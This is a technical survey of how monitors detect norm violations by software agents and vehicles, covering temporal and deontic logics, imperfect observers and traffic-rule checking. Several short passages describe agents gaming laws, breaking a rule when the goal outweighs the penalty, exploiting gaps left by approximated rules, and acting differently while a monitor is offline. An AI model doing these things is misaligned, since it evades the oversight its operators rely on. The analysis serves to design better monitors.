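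The violation rule relies on the absence of a payment. Fornara and colleagues describe events in OWL, a standard language for data on the web. OWL reasoning programs treat missing information as unknown, so they can't conclude from an empty record that nobody paid, and the production rules have to draw that conclusion instead. That conclusion is reliable only if payments are reported promptly, and the framework assumes that during monitoring each event enters the record when it happens. If B's owner paid at 18:00 on Tuesday but the bank reported it at 19:00, the monitor would already have recorded a violation.

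OWL is instead useful for writing laws in general terms, without listing every action they cover. If the designer has stated that playing an audio file is a way of using it, the reasoning program infers that a ban on use also covers playing.

T-Norm keeps exceptions outside the law, so that a city can add one without rewriting a rule that is already in force. There are three kinds:

- An exception can stop the law from being activated, as for the ambulance.
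- It can excuse an action that the law regulates. Italian libraries may not lend a DVD for two years after its release, but teachers may borrow it anyway. The release of the DVD activates this ban, and at that time nobody knows who will ask for it, so the exception has to apply to the loan.
- It can depend on an unrelated event. People with a positive Covid-19 test must stay at home for 15 days, but they may leave if the house is on fire.

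Exceptions take priority over the law, and exceptions to exceptions take priority over both. Permissions therefore appear only as exceptions to prohibitions.

An exception can also give an agent a way around the law. As written, the fire exception applies no matter who started the fire, so it would also release somebody who set the house alight to leave. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls a related problem "norm avoidance", in which an agent that learns by trial and error ends up gaming the laws.

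Fornara and colleagues tested T-Norm with a Java prototype, translating the example laws by hand. They do not report how fast it ran or how it performed with a large number of events.

### After a violation

In the table, B's owner gains nothing by paying late, because the rules contain no way to repair a violation. Most legal systems do have one. A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises because somebody has breached another duty. Legalese's *regulative deontics*, part of the documentation for a programming language for contracts, gives the example of a borrower who pays an instalment late. Once the borrower has paid the penalty and interest, the contract continues as if the payment had been on time.

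Governatori distinguishes two forms of this second duty. In the ordinary form, it arises whenever somebody does the forbidden thing. In the compensatory form, it arises only if doing so was a violation, and fulfilling it makes the situation lawful again, though less good than if there had been no violation. The distinction matters when the first action may have been allowed. For example, a law in the ordinary form that required anyone who collected personal data to destroy it would also apply to an agency with a court order to collect and keep the data.

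The repair needs its own deadline, or the monitor can never report that a violation has gone unrepaired. According to Fornara and colleagues, a model by Álvarez-Napagao and colleagues included such a time limit. Repeated violations are another difficulty. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes a logic that only marks a state in which somebody has violated a law. This is enough for certain contrary-to-duty cases, but the logic cannot represent several violations of the same law. A borrower who paid late in March and again in April would need two penalties, which is easier to handle if each instalment has its own instance of the law.

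Some agents will break a law when the goal is worth more to them than the penalty. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes a planning agent for earthquake relief that weighs the value of its goals against the penalties for violations. Running a hospital is worth 25 units and requires a water supply. One law requires the agent to stop distributing water for two time units once it detects poison, and the penalty for violating it is 10 units. If the agent could run the hospital only by continuing to distribute water, it would gain a net 15 units by breaking the law. A monitor would report the violation correctly, but the penalty would be too low to prevent it.

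### Can temporal logic express a legal norm?

*Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, a review of 2024, finds that LTL seems to be the most popular language for compliance rules, and that researchers still dispute whether it is suitable. LTL has no basic notion of permission, obligation or prohibition. Governatori's paper, published at a conference on artificial intelligence and law in 2015, tries to show that this leads to wrong verdicts. He invents a privacy act based on Australian law:

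1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an agency without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information. But the agency never had permission to collect it, so under section 3 its collection of medical information was illegal and remains so. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed, though he calls this only a "pseudo empirical" check.

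To translate the act into LTL, he writes a prohibition as "always not". In deontic logic, an action is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. The opposite of "always not" is "eventually", so he writes a permission as "eventually". Let C stand for a court order, A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it and D for collecting medical information. His four formulas then amount to this:

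- If not C, then either A never happens, or A happens and B follows.
- If C, then A eventually happens.
- If A never happens, then D never happens.
- If A eventually happens, then D eventually happens.

The agency's run satisfies all four formulas. The agency collected personal information and then destroyed it, which satisfies the first. There was no court order, so the second does not apply. The third imposes no requirement because A happened, and the fourth holds because D happened. The formulas therefore accept a run that the lawyers consider illegal.

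Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "You may do A" does not mean "you will do A". They write the act in ordinary LTL by describing three kinds of run:

- fully compliant: always ( C or (not A and not D) )
- weakly compliant: eventually (not C and A), and always ( (not C and A) → eventually B ), and always ( not C → not D )
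- violating: eventually ( not C and ( D or (A and not eventually B) ) )

Every possible run falls into exactly one of these groups. The table applies both translations to six simple runs. The court order is in force throughout the last two.

| Run | Under the act | Governatori's formulas | Alechina and colleagues' formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| no order, nothing collected | lawful | accept | fully compliant |
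| no order, A, then B | excused | reject | weakly compliant |
| no order, A and D, then B | illegal | accept | violating |
| no order, A, never B | illegal | reject | violating |
| order, nothing collected | lawful | reject | fully compliant |
| order, A only | lawful | reject | fully compliant |

Governatori's formulas give the wrong answer in four of the six cases, and he discusses only one of those four. Under them, an agency with a court order would break the law by not using it, or by collecting personal information without also collecting medical information. He notes that his formulas make "A eventually happens" and "D eventually happens" equivalent and considers this harmless for his purpose. But this equivalence means the translation fails even where no violation or compensation is involved, so the example is weak evidence against LTL itself.

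Governatori concedes that he has refuted only one translation, and he anticipates this kind of reply. People could write formulas that describe the lawful runs, but they would first have to do the legal reasoning to work out which runs are lawful. This is a better argument than the paradox. Section 3 of the act refers to a permission. Alechina and colleagues worked out that the permission depends on the court order, and they refer directly to the order instead. If parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent, somebody would have to change every C in the formulas to "court order or consent". In a language with permissions, it would be enough to add one rule, from which the permission to collect medical information would follow.

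The LTL formulas are adequate in principle for monitoring, which only requires identifying the runs that are violations. To work well in an observer, though, "eventually B" needs a deadline, as Alechina and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Each destruction also has to be tied to the right file, for example by writing the rule in MFOTL. Otherwise, an agency that illegally collected two people's files could excuse both collections by destroying one file.

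### Languages with permissions and violations

Defeasible logic lets one rule override another. Combined with obligations and permissions, it can follow the text of the privacy act closely:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden.
- If there is a court order, collecting it is permitted. This overrides the first rule.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden.
- If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information. This overrides the third rule.

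Under another rule, destroying the data compensates for collecting it illegally. Without a court order, nothing overrides the ban on collecting personal information, so collecting medical information isn't permitted either. Destroying the data compensates for one violation but doesn't permit any collection, so the agency's collection of medical information remains illegal, as the lawyers said.

*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) presents a tool called Regorous and criticises LTL-based tools for failing to capture violations, compensation and different types of obligation. Regorous's developers report successful tests on problems of industrial size. Modgil and colleagues object that defeasible logic, which Regorous uses, is cumbersome for handling repeated violations of the same law because it was not designed for them.

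Governatori shows that the paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, so changing the logic doesn't by itself remove it. He suspects that it affects any logic in which an action is permitted if it occurs in at least one acceptable situation, because a compensated violation still leads to an acceptable situation.

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines temporal operators with explicit statements that something is obligatory, forbidden, fulfilled or violated. It also distinguishes explicit permission from a lack of evidence for a prohibition. One test case is the "gentle murder" paradox, in which an agent must not kill, but if it does, it must kill gently. Killing gently is still killing, so once the agent kills, the rules both forbid and require killing. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. Soldà and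 colleagues allow an obligation and a prohibition of the same thing to coexist if the agent has already violated one of them.

This expressive power makes reasoning harder. Deciding whether a set of formulas in their logic can be satisfied is EXPSPACE-complete, so it may take memory exponential in the length of the formulas. For a restricted part of the logic, however, they give an efficient translation into LTL. People can use that part to write laws with permissions and violations, and a program can then produce the LTL formulas, which answers much of Governatori's objection.

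### Who decides what the text means

People still have to turn the legal text into rules. SCAAR relied on an expert for this, and Alcaraz notes that the users of a normative system often have to write its laws by hand. He considers it even harder to find every reason that suspends a law or brings it back into force, and develops an algorithm to extract these reasons.

Neither Modgil and colleagues nor Fornara and colleagues measured how often a translation goes wrong, but mistakes are easy to make, even for specialists. In the manuscript of Modgil and colleagues' article, one line of the purchase example lacks a "not" before "payment received". With that line, a buyer who accepted the goods and never paid would not count as a violator, and the monitor would report the obligation as fulfilled after seven days. The network diagram has the correct version. The article also defines "not violated"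 as the state in which somebody has used a permission, but its algorithm reports that use in the opposite state.

Other errors come from the wording of the law. In the Milan example, suppose a car enters the area at 17:00, leaves, and enters again at 17:30. The English sentence doesn't make clear whether the owner owes six euros or twelve. The T-Norm rule creates an instance for every entry and requires a payment for each, so whoever wrote it chose twelve, perhaps without noticing.

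The parties to a private contract can settle such questions themselves, and Modgil and colleagues want them to record the agreement before monitoring begins, so that nobody can easily contest a penalty later. Public law does not allow this. Governatori says that only a court, or another body with the power to interpret the act, could confirm his reading of it. Alcaraz builds on a system in which advisers representing, for example, the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement argue about which laws apply in a given situation. They can reach a decision while the agent is running, but a court may still disagree. If a court ruled that one payment covers the whole day, every violation the Milan monitor had reported for an unpaid second entry would be a false alarm.

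## Observers that cannot see everything (2009 onwards)

An observer that receives too little information may be unable to check a law, even when people agree on exactly what the law means. Much of the earlier work on monitoring agents set this problem aside. Modgil and colleagues, for example, relied on trusted observers to report the facts that a contract mentions.

### One hundred copies

Suppose a company forbids its agent to copy files to outside addresses. In one day the agent copies 100 files, three of them to outside addresses. The instrumentation reports every copy to the monitor as "copy", without the address. Since the 100 reports are identical, the monitor can only treat them all alike or choose among them at random.

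| Policy | Violations reported | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every copy | 3 | 0 | 97 |
| Report no copy | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Report one copy in ten at random (average) | 0.3 | 2.7 | 9.7 |

Reporting more copies reduces the misses but adds false alarms in proportion. Whatever share of copies the monitor reports, on average only 3 percent of its reports are correct, because 3 percent of all copies are violations. The monitor could also answer "undecided" every time. This finds no more violations than reporting nothing, but the supervisor then knows that nobody is checking the law, whereas if the monitor reports nothing, the agent appears to have complied.

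Suppose the instrumentation also reports which tool the agent used. The upload tool can reach only outside addresses, the shared drive is internal, and e-mail can go anywhere.

| Tool | Copies | To outside addresses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload tool | 2 | 2 | violated |
| E-mail | 21 | 1 | undecided |
| Shared drive | 77 | 0 | no violation |

The monitor now finds two of the three violations with no false alarms, although it still never receives an address. It only needs enough information to tell lawful copies from unlawful ones.

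### Runs that look the same

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a definition. They describe a monitor as a function m that gives, for each run r, the set m(r) of all runs that might have occurred as far as the monitor can tell. For a given law, the monitor detects:

- a violation, if every run in m(r) breaks the law;
- compliance, if every run in m(r) obeys the law;
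- neither, if m(r) contains runs of both kinds. They call this result "indifference".

Later events may settle the "undecided" verdict of three-valued LTL, but indifference concerns whole runs, so waiting doesn't help.

A monitor is sound for a law if every violation it detects is real, complete if it detects every violation, and sufficient if it is both. The monitor that reads the tool names is sound but not complete, because it misses the e-mail to an outside address. Any monitor that always counts the actual run among those it considers possible is sound, since it detects a violation only when all of those runs violate the law. A monitor that relies on a noisy camera may rule out the actual run and so raise false alarms. Dastani and colleagues also distinguish monitors that make errors from accurate monitors with a limited view. Sensors on vehicles often both make errors and have a limited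 view.

The simplest monitors that Bulling and colleagues study check whether a run satisfies a single LTL formula, which divides all runs into two groups. Unless every possible run obeys the law or every run breaks it, such a monitor is sufficient only if its formula is equivalent to the law or to its negation. A complicated law therefore needs an equally complicated formula, or several monitors.

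### Combining monitors

Combining two monitors keeps only the runs that are possible according to both, which gives the set m₁(r) ∩ m₂(r). Together, k yes-or-no monitors can divide the runs into up to 2^k groups, instead of the two that a single monitor gives.

Bulling and colleagues illustrate this with two cars that approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. If both are waiting, the car from the right goes first, and they must never be on the narrow stretch together. Three monitors each ask one question about the moment when the left car enters:

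- A: was the right car waiting, and did it stay there?
- B: was the right car on the narrow stretch, and did it stay there?
- C: did the right car enter at the same moment?

Each question is an "if … then" formula, so the answer is also "yes" when the left car never enters.

| What happens | A | B | C | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left car enters while the right car waits | yes | no | no | broken |
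| Left car enters while the right car stays on the narrow stretch | no | yes | no | broken |
| Both enter together | no | no | yes | broken |
| Left car enters as the right car leaves, or later | no | no | no | obeyed |
| Left car never enters | yes | yes | yes | obeyed |

None of the three is enough alone. A "yes" from A, for example, may mean either that the left car pushed in or that it never moved. Together they are enough, because the law is broken exactly when one answer is "yes" and the other two are "no".

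Designers can check whether monitors are sufficient before deployment if they have a model of the system. The model must include every step that agents could take, but it need not predict which steps they will take. In theory, a sufficient monitor always exists, because a monitor could check the law itself. Deciding whether a particular monitor or combination of monitors is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a given set contains any sufficient selection. Both problems are therefore about as hard as LTL model checking.

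### The nearest law that the observer can check

If better instrumentation costs too much, designers can change the law instead. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to replace a law with the closest one that the available monitor can check completely. In its example, the speed limit on part of a ring road is 60 mph, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70, so the replacement law forbids driving faster than 70, and the monitor misses every car that travels at 70.

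The method replaces each part of the law with a condition the monitor can observe. An inner approximation is the broadest observable condition that guarantees the original. An outer approximation is the narrowest observable condition that holds whenever the original does. For example, if the original condition is "the copy goes to an outside address", the inner approximation is "the agent used the upload tool", and the outer one is "the agent used the upload tool or e-mail".

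| Part of the law | In a prohibition | In an obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that activates it | inner | inner |
| What it forbids or requires | inner | outer |
| Deadline | outer | inner |

The new prohibition applies in fewer situations, forbids less and may end sooner. The new obligation also applies in fewer situations, but more actions fulfil it and its deadline may be later. Anyone who breaks the new law has therefore also broken the original, so nobody suffers an undeserved penalty. Alechina and colleagues prove that no other replacement with this guarantee misses fewer violations.

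For the file copies, the replacement law bans the upload tool and catches two of the three violations. If the monitor receives only the word "copy", nothing it observes guarantees that the file went to an outside address, so the replacement law forbids nothing. A company that feared leaks more than false alarms might prefer to forbid e-mail as well, which would catch all three violations but also report 20 lawful e-mails. Alechina and colleagues' definition of an approximation rules out this wider ban.

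Agents can exploit the difference between the two laws. Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which law is in force so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. But an agent that knows this also knows that it can drive at 70 or send files by e-mail without penalty. In another of their examples, a university requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. A program can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. A lecturer who sent a grade and some filler would pass that check.

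The replacement must also remain valid if the system changes. If all outside copies so far happened on Fridays, a ban on Friday copies would match the record, but only by coincidence. Alechina and colleagues therefore require the guarantee to hold in every system that fits the stated background facts, such as that the upload tool reaches only outside addresses. Their method can take time exponential in the size of the laws. They also show that the problem is at least as hard as another logical problem whose shortest solutions are probably exponentially long in some cases, so a much faster general method is unlikely.

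### Working out what nobody observed

In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) infer the actions a monitor missed from the situation before and after them. They do this without changing the law or the instrumentation, since an online marketplace, for example, cannot change trading law to suit its monitor.

In their example, three robots move between six offices, a to f, and each robot makes one move at every step. No robot may enter an office that another robot occupies at the start of the step. Robot 1 starts in a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. In the first step, a camera records robot 1 moving from a to b, and the other two robots move where no camera can record them. Using the camera records alone, the monitor would find no violation in this step. With inference it finds two:

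1. In the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving office a, so robot 3 must have been there after the first step.
2. Robot 3 started in e, so it must have moved from e to a. Robot 1 occupied a at the start of that step, so robot 3 broke the law.
3. Robot 2 started in d, where the corridors lead only to a and e. Other robots occupied both offices, so robot 2 broke the law wherever it went.

Criado and Such call robot 3's violation "identified" because the monitor can determine which action broke the law, and robot 2's "discovered" because the monitor can determine only that some violation occurred.

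The exact version of the algorithm lists every combination of unobserved actions that fits the known facts and accepts the actions that appear in all of them. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so 20 unobserved robots with three possible moves each give 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. The approximate version lists each robot's possible moves separately, so it checks only 60. However, it may keep an action that the exact version would exclude, such as lifting a crate that takes two robots when no other robot could have helped.

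Criado and Such tested both versions in simulated buildings with random corridors and cameras. The robots chose their moves at random for 100 steps, and each simulation ran 100 times. Large buildings had up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The exact version was too slow for most of these buildings, so they compared it with the approximate one in buildings with at most ten offices and five robots. The table gives the percentage of violations that each version found. For the approximate version, the first number is the percentage identified and the second is the additional percentage discovered.

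| Corridors with cameras | Large, no inference | Large, approximate | Small, no inference | Small, exact | Small, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |

In the small buildings, inference roughly doubled the number of violations found when cameras covered 20 or 40 percent of the corridors. The two versions found almost the same number because this example has only one law and the robots' moves don't depend on one another.

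Criado and Such ran another 1,000 simulations with randomly generated actions and laws, in which some actions required other agents to act at the same time. The exact version had a clear advantage in these simulations. With few agents and a 40 percent chance of observing each action, it found 56 percent of violations, compared with 45 percent for the approximate version and 32 percent for the monitor without inference.

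Inference helps much more when agents have few options, because the monitor can infer little about an agent that can do almost anything at each step. In large buildings with only as many corridors as offices, the approximate version identified 98 percent of violations, compared with 51 percent without inference. When corridors linked every pair of offices, it identified 49 percent and discovered another 7 percent, compared with 42 percent without inference.

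The simulated robots also did not try to avoid the cameras, though an agent with something to hide might. The monitor always had a correct description of the building and the possible actions, so the simulations do not show how many false alarms a wrong description would cause.

### What must be known for inference to be sound

*Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) proves that a related monitor reports only real violations if several assumptions about the system hold. The robot example shows what can go wrong when they don't.

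- The monitor has a complete list of possible actions, with their conditions and effects. If the map omits a corridor from d to f, robot 2 may have gone to f, which was empty, and broken no law.
- Each action always has the same effect. If a robot's motor sometimes fails, the robot may still be in the office it tried to leave.
- Only the agents' actions change the situation. If a technician carries robot 3 from e to a, the monitor will blame the robot for a move it never made.
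- Observations may be incomplete but must be accurate. A camera that mistakes robot 2 for robot 3 can lead to a false conclusion about both.
- The monitor knows the complete starting situation. Criado and Such's algorithm can start without this knowledge, but it can then infer less.

The conclusion about robot 2 also requires the monitor to rule out that the robot stayed in d. Otherwise, the monitor could not report a violation. In the random simulations, Criado and Such assume that the monitor can always detect when an agent has done nothing.

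It takes stronger evidence to prove that an agent broke an obligation than to prove that it broke a prohibition. One observed action can prove that an agent broke a prohibition, but a monitor can prove that an agent failed to act only if the action was certain to have been reported to it. Criado's monitor therefore reports an unfulfilled obligation only if its equipment covers the required action. Otherwise, a missing record does not show that the agent failed to act. The same limit applies when an agent's log omits fields that a law mentions.

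### Choosing what to observe on a limited budget

Criado mainly asks which equipment to install when the budget can't cover all of it. In the example, a smart home has a budget of 5 and three laws: nobody may raise the thermostat, nobody may lower it, and nobody may open the window while the air conditioner is on.

| Equipment | Cost | Laws the monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Window sensor | 1 | none |
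| Air-conditioner control | 5 | both thermostat laws |
| Both | 6 | all three |

The window sensor is cheap but useless on its own, because it detects when somebody opens the window but not whether the air conditioner is on. If somebody turns on the air conditioner, raises the temperature and then opens the window, the control detects one of the two violations and the sensor detects neither.

Finding the best selection is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Criado therefore gives each selection a score and uses a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the item that raises the score most. The method runs once ignoring cost and once dividing each item's gain by its cost, then keeps the better result. Because the score has diminishing returns, meaning that an item never adds more to a selection than to a smaller selection within it, the method guarantees at least ½(1 − 1/e),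 or about 32 percent, of the best possible score. It usually does much better.

The score is only a rough guide. It adds up the share of each law's parts that the equipment can observe. The air-conditioner control covers two of the three parts of the window law, so it gets two thirds of a point for that law, even though the monitor can't check the law without observing the window.

In random simulations with at most ten pieces of equipment, the greedy monitor detected 89 percent of the violations and fulfilments that the best possible selection detected. It detected 7 to 16 percent more than a monitor that bought the cheapest items. Criado also compared it with a monitor that predicted the agents' next actions and chose its equipment again at every step. That monitor detected slightly more when Criado varied the budget in the random simulations, but it took far longer and did worse on four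 standard planning problems.

Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi study a similar problem in which each violation carries a penalty. They look for the combination of monitors that gives the system the highest overall utility, and test several approximate methods because an exact solution is hard to find.

### Several observers and late events

In a distributed system, the events that a law mentions may be split among several observers, as with SCAAR's law about two agents. If one computer logs the approvals of customer records and another logs the deletions, their observers have to share information to reach a verdict.

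Testerink, Bulling and Dastani, in *A Model for Collaborative Runtime Verification*, propose a network of local monitors for such cases. Each monitor checks what it can from what it observes and can also use information sent by other monitors. Colombo and Falcone, in *Organising LTL Monitors over Distributed Systems with a Global Clock*, start with a law about the whole system, so the people writing the law don't have to know which computer records which event. A program then has to divide the law among smaller monitors across the network.

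The global clock in their title matters because the order of events often decides the verdict. Suppose there is no global clock, and each computer's clock may be wrong by up to two seconds in either direction. If the approval is timestamped 10:00:01 and the deletion 10:00:04, the recorded gap is three seconds, but the two clock errors could add up to four. The deletion may have come first, so the verdict must be "undecided". If the recorded gap were five seconds, the order would be certain.

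Reports of events may also arrive late. If an observer judges events as they arrive, it will raise a false alarm when the report of the deletion arrives before that of an earlier approval. If no report can take longer than five seconds, the observer can wait that long and then sort the reports by timestamp. This avoids the false alarm if the timestamps are accurate, but delays every verdict. To prevent a deletion that breaks the rule, the system would have to hold back each deletion for the same time. If there is no limit on the delay, the observer can never rule out that the report of an earlier approval is still on its way, however long it waits.

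Observers that work at their own pace and may crash can return the same verdicts for a lawful run and an unlawful one, even with four possible verdicts, including "presumably violated". This can happen when two observers together check two laws, each requiring that a request receive an acknowledgement. More detailed verdicts are then needed to tell the runs apart.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) distinguishes imperfect information from missing events and assumes traces without gaps. Its problem is therefore closer to the file copies, where the monitor receives every event but not the address, than to the corridors without cameras. The paper uses active and reactive monitors to manage imperfect information while the system runs. It also describes other methods for incomplete or conflicting logs, imprecise timestamps and events that arrive out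 of order.

Where the trace does have gaps, researchers often estimate the missing events using probabilities. Suppose the file monitor loses its connection while the agent makes 20 copies. If each copy independently has a 3 percent chance of going outside, the probability of at least one violation is:

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46

This might justify inspecting the 20 files, but it doesn't prove that the agent broke the law. The estimate also depends on the agent behaving the same way during the gap as it did before. If the agent can tell when the monitor is offline and copies files outside only then, the 3 percent figure doesn't apply to those 20 copies.

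## Robots and road vehicles: checking the rules of the physical world (2013–2026)

A database reports a deletion as a single event, but a car's sensors produce streams of numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, which a program has to turn into the events that a law mentions. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes a common design for robots, aircraft and satellites, in which control systems handle continuous movement and a separate agent makes the high-level choices. The agent rarely uses exact sensor values. The control systems alert it when a value passes a threshold, usually with a simple yes or no.

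An observer can use the same kind of alert, and the logics for approvals and deletions then still apply. However, a yes-or-no verdict does not show how close the case was. If the law requires a gap of 50 metres, a car that follows at 49.9 metres gets the same verdict as one that follows at 10 metres.

### By how much a rule is kept or broken

Signal temporal logic, or STL, keeps the numbers. Its basic statements compare measured quantities, as in "the gap is at least 50 metres", and its temporal operators can have time limits. Each formula has a robustness value, which is positive if the run obeys the formula and negative if the run breaks it. The size of the value shows by how much. It follows from a few rules:

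- For "the gap is at least d", the robustness is the gap minus d.
- "Not A" reverses the sign of A's value.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" takes the larger.
- "Always A" takes the smallest value of A in the period concerned, and "eventually A" takes the largest.

A safe-distance rule also needs a formula for d. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, use one from a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. With v_r for the speed of the rear car and v_f for that of the front car, both in metres per second, it is:

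d = 0.458 v_r + 0.251 + (v_r + 0.978)² / 4.272 − v_f² / 15.25

The formula assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes hard, while the rear car keeps accelerating during a reaction time of 0.458 seconds and then brakes gently. If both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the required gap is 9.2 + 0.3 + 103.0 − 26.2, or about 86 metres. In the invented example below, the front car slows down and the rear car reacts late.

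| Time | Rear car | Front car | Gap | Required gap | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 98 m | 86.2 m | +11.8 |
| 1 s | 20 m/s | 18 m/s | 97 m | 91.2 m | +5.8 |
| 2 s | 20 m/s | 16 m/s | 94 m | 95.6 m | −1.6 |
| 3 s | 18 m/s | 16 m/s | 91 m | 76.0 m | +15.0 |

The rule "always keep the safe distance" has a robustness of −1.6, the smallest value in the last column, so the rear car broke it by 1.6 metres. A milder rule might require the driver to restore the safe distance within one second. In STL this is "always (eventually, within one second, the gap is safe)". The larger of each pair of neighbouring values is 11.8 for the pair starting at 0 seconds, 5.8 at 1 second and 15.0 at 2 seconds. The smallest of these is 5.8, which is positive, so the driver obeyed the milder rule.

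The robustness can also serve as a warning. It fell by half between 0 and 1 seconds, before the car broke any rule, whereas a three-valued monitor would have reported "undecided" at both times. But the values are hard to compare across rules that use different units. A car that is 2 metres too close and 5 km/h too fast has values of −2 and −5, which doesn't mean the speeding is worse. Designers have to scale the values before combining such rules.

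### From the highway code to formulas

According to Yu and colleagues, early formal versions of traffic law used logics that could not express the order of events in a manoeuvre, and researchers later turned to temporal logic. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi and colleagues (2017) wrote German overtaking rules in LTL, then used a proof assistant to replace vague terms such as "safe distance" with conditions on position and speed that a program can check.

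Maierhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, expressed German motorway rules in metric temporal logic and used court decisions to settle details that the statute leaves open. The logic can set time limits, which are useful when another car cuts in. The driver behind is then too close through no fault of their own, so the formula allows a short time to restore the distance.

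Yu and colleagues argue that a safety model such as RSS suits a vehicle's own planning but not regulation, because it is so strict that most drivers break it and few would accept a penalty for doing so. In the example above, the rear car was 1.6 metres closer than RSS allows. The Chinese regulation they study requires a gap of only 50 metres on a highway at speeds below 100 km/h, and the same car met that requirement with 41 metres to spare.

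### Giving "not impede" a number

The road traffic chapter of the Chinese regulation has 49 articles, 25 of which concern driving motor vehicles. Yu and colleagues chose six that cover speed, distance, manoeuvres and right of way.

| Article | What the law requires | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | keep to the speed limits, including a minimum of 100 km/h in the left of two highway lanes | the speed lies between the limits |
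| 80 | keep at least 50 m from the car ahead when driving below 100 km/h | the gap exceeds 50 m |
| 82.6 | do not drive on or over the lane line | no more than 6 s on the line |
| 44 | do not impede others when changing lanes | more than 1.8 s to a collision with the car ahead, and enough distance to the car behind in the new lane |
| 38.1 | obey traffic lights | the colour of the light when the car crosses the stop line |
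| 38.2 | do not interfere with oncoming traffic when turning | more than 3.4 s between the two cars' arrivals at the crossing point |

Each formula has the form "trigger → judgment". The distance rule, for example, applies only if the car is on the main part of a highway, drives below 100 km/h and has another car ahead. The triggers are nested, because overtaking includes two lane changes and each lane change includes some time on the line. The monitor starts with the simplest triggers and checks a larger manoeuvre only if they hold.

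The regulation gives no numbers for "impede", "interfere" or driving on the line, so Yu and colleagues took the numbers from recordings of Chinese drivers. The aerial highway recordings last about five hours and contain 53,761 vehicle paths. Another set covers about 16 hours of traffic at four city intersections and contains 30,953 paths.

The limit for driving on the line was the simplest to set. In 1,753 complete lane changes, 99 percent of vehicles crossed the line within 6 seconds, so the monitor reports any vehicle that takes longer.

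For the other vague terms, Yu and colleagues use two principles, "No Crashes" and "No Changes". A manoeuvre must leave enough room to avoid a crash, and it must not make another driver brake or steer noticeably. They count braking as noticeable from 0.7 m/s², the level below which a United Nations regulation says the brake lights should stay off. Of 767 usable lane changes, 33 clearly disturbed the car behind. From these data they derived the minimum distance to that car:

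minimum distance = 13.6 − 3.4 Δv

Here Δv is the speed of the car changing lanes minus the speed of the car behind, in metres per second. At equal speeds the car changing lanes needs 13.6 metres. If it is 5 m/s slower, it needs 30.6 metres, and if it is more than 4 m/s faster, it needs none. The formula never requires more than 50 metres, whereas RSS requires 86 metres between two cars that are both travelling at 20 m/s. A threshold based on common behaviour is easier to justify to drivers, but it makes common bad habits lawful.

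No line separates the harmless lane changes from the disturbing ones, because some drivers brake early and others don't brake at all. The chosen formula has a false-positive rate of 24 percent. In the tuning data, it flagged 160 harmless lane changes and missed 8 disturbing ones. The threshold for turning has a false-positive rate of 6 percent, with 9 false reports and 42 misses. Yu and colleagues say that a monitor for regulators should produce few false positives, and 24 percent is hard to reconcile with that aim.

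### What the monitor reported

Yu and colleagues then ran the monitor on every vehicle in both sets of recordings. The percentages below cover only the cases where the rule's trigger applied.

| Rule | Cases checked | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 18,953 | 18,017 | 95.06% |
| Following distance | 18,261 | 15,423 | 84.46% |
| Driving on the line | 4,181 | 169 | 4.04% |
| Lane change | 3,729 | 718 | 19.25% |
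| Traffic lights | 12,994 | 1,288 | 9.91% |
| Turning across traffic | 5,467 | 101 | 1.85% |

The speed and distance figures come from congested highways. One car drove at 55.5 km/h, 19.7 metres behind the car ahead, in a lane with a minimum speed of 100 km/h. This is a violation under the formula, but the driver could not have reached the minimum speed without hitting someone. The statute gives exact numbers for both rules, so they needed no interpretation, yet they produced the least useful reports. A regulator would first have to add an exception for congestion.

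In 704 of the 718 lane-change cases, the only fault was too little distance to the car behind, which is the rule with the high false-positive rate, so many of these reports may be false alarms. Yu and colleagues also set the highway thresholds on the same recordings, so the counts don't show how well the thresholds would work on other roads.

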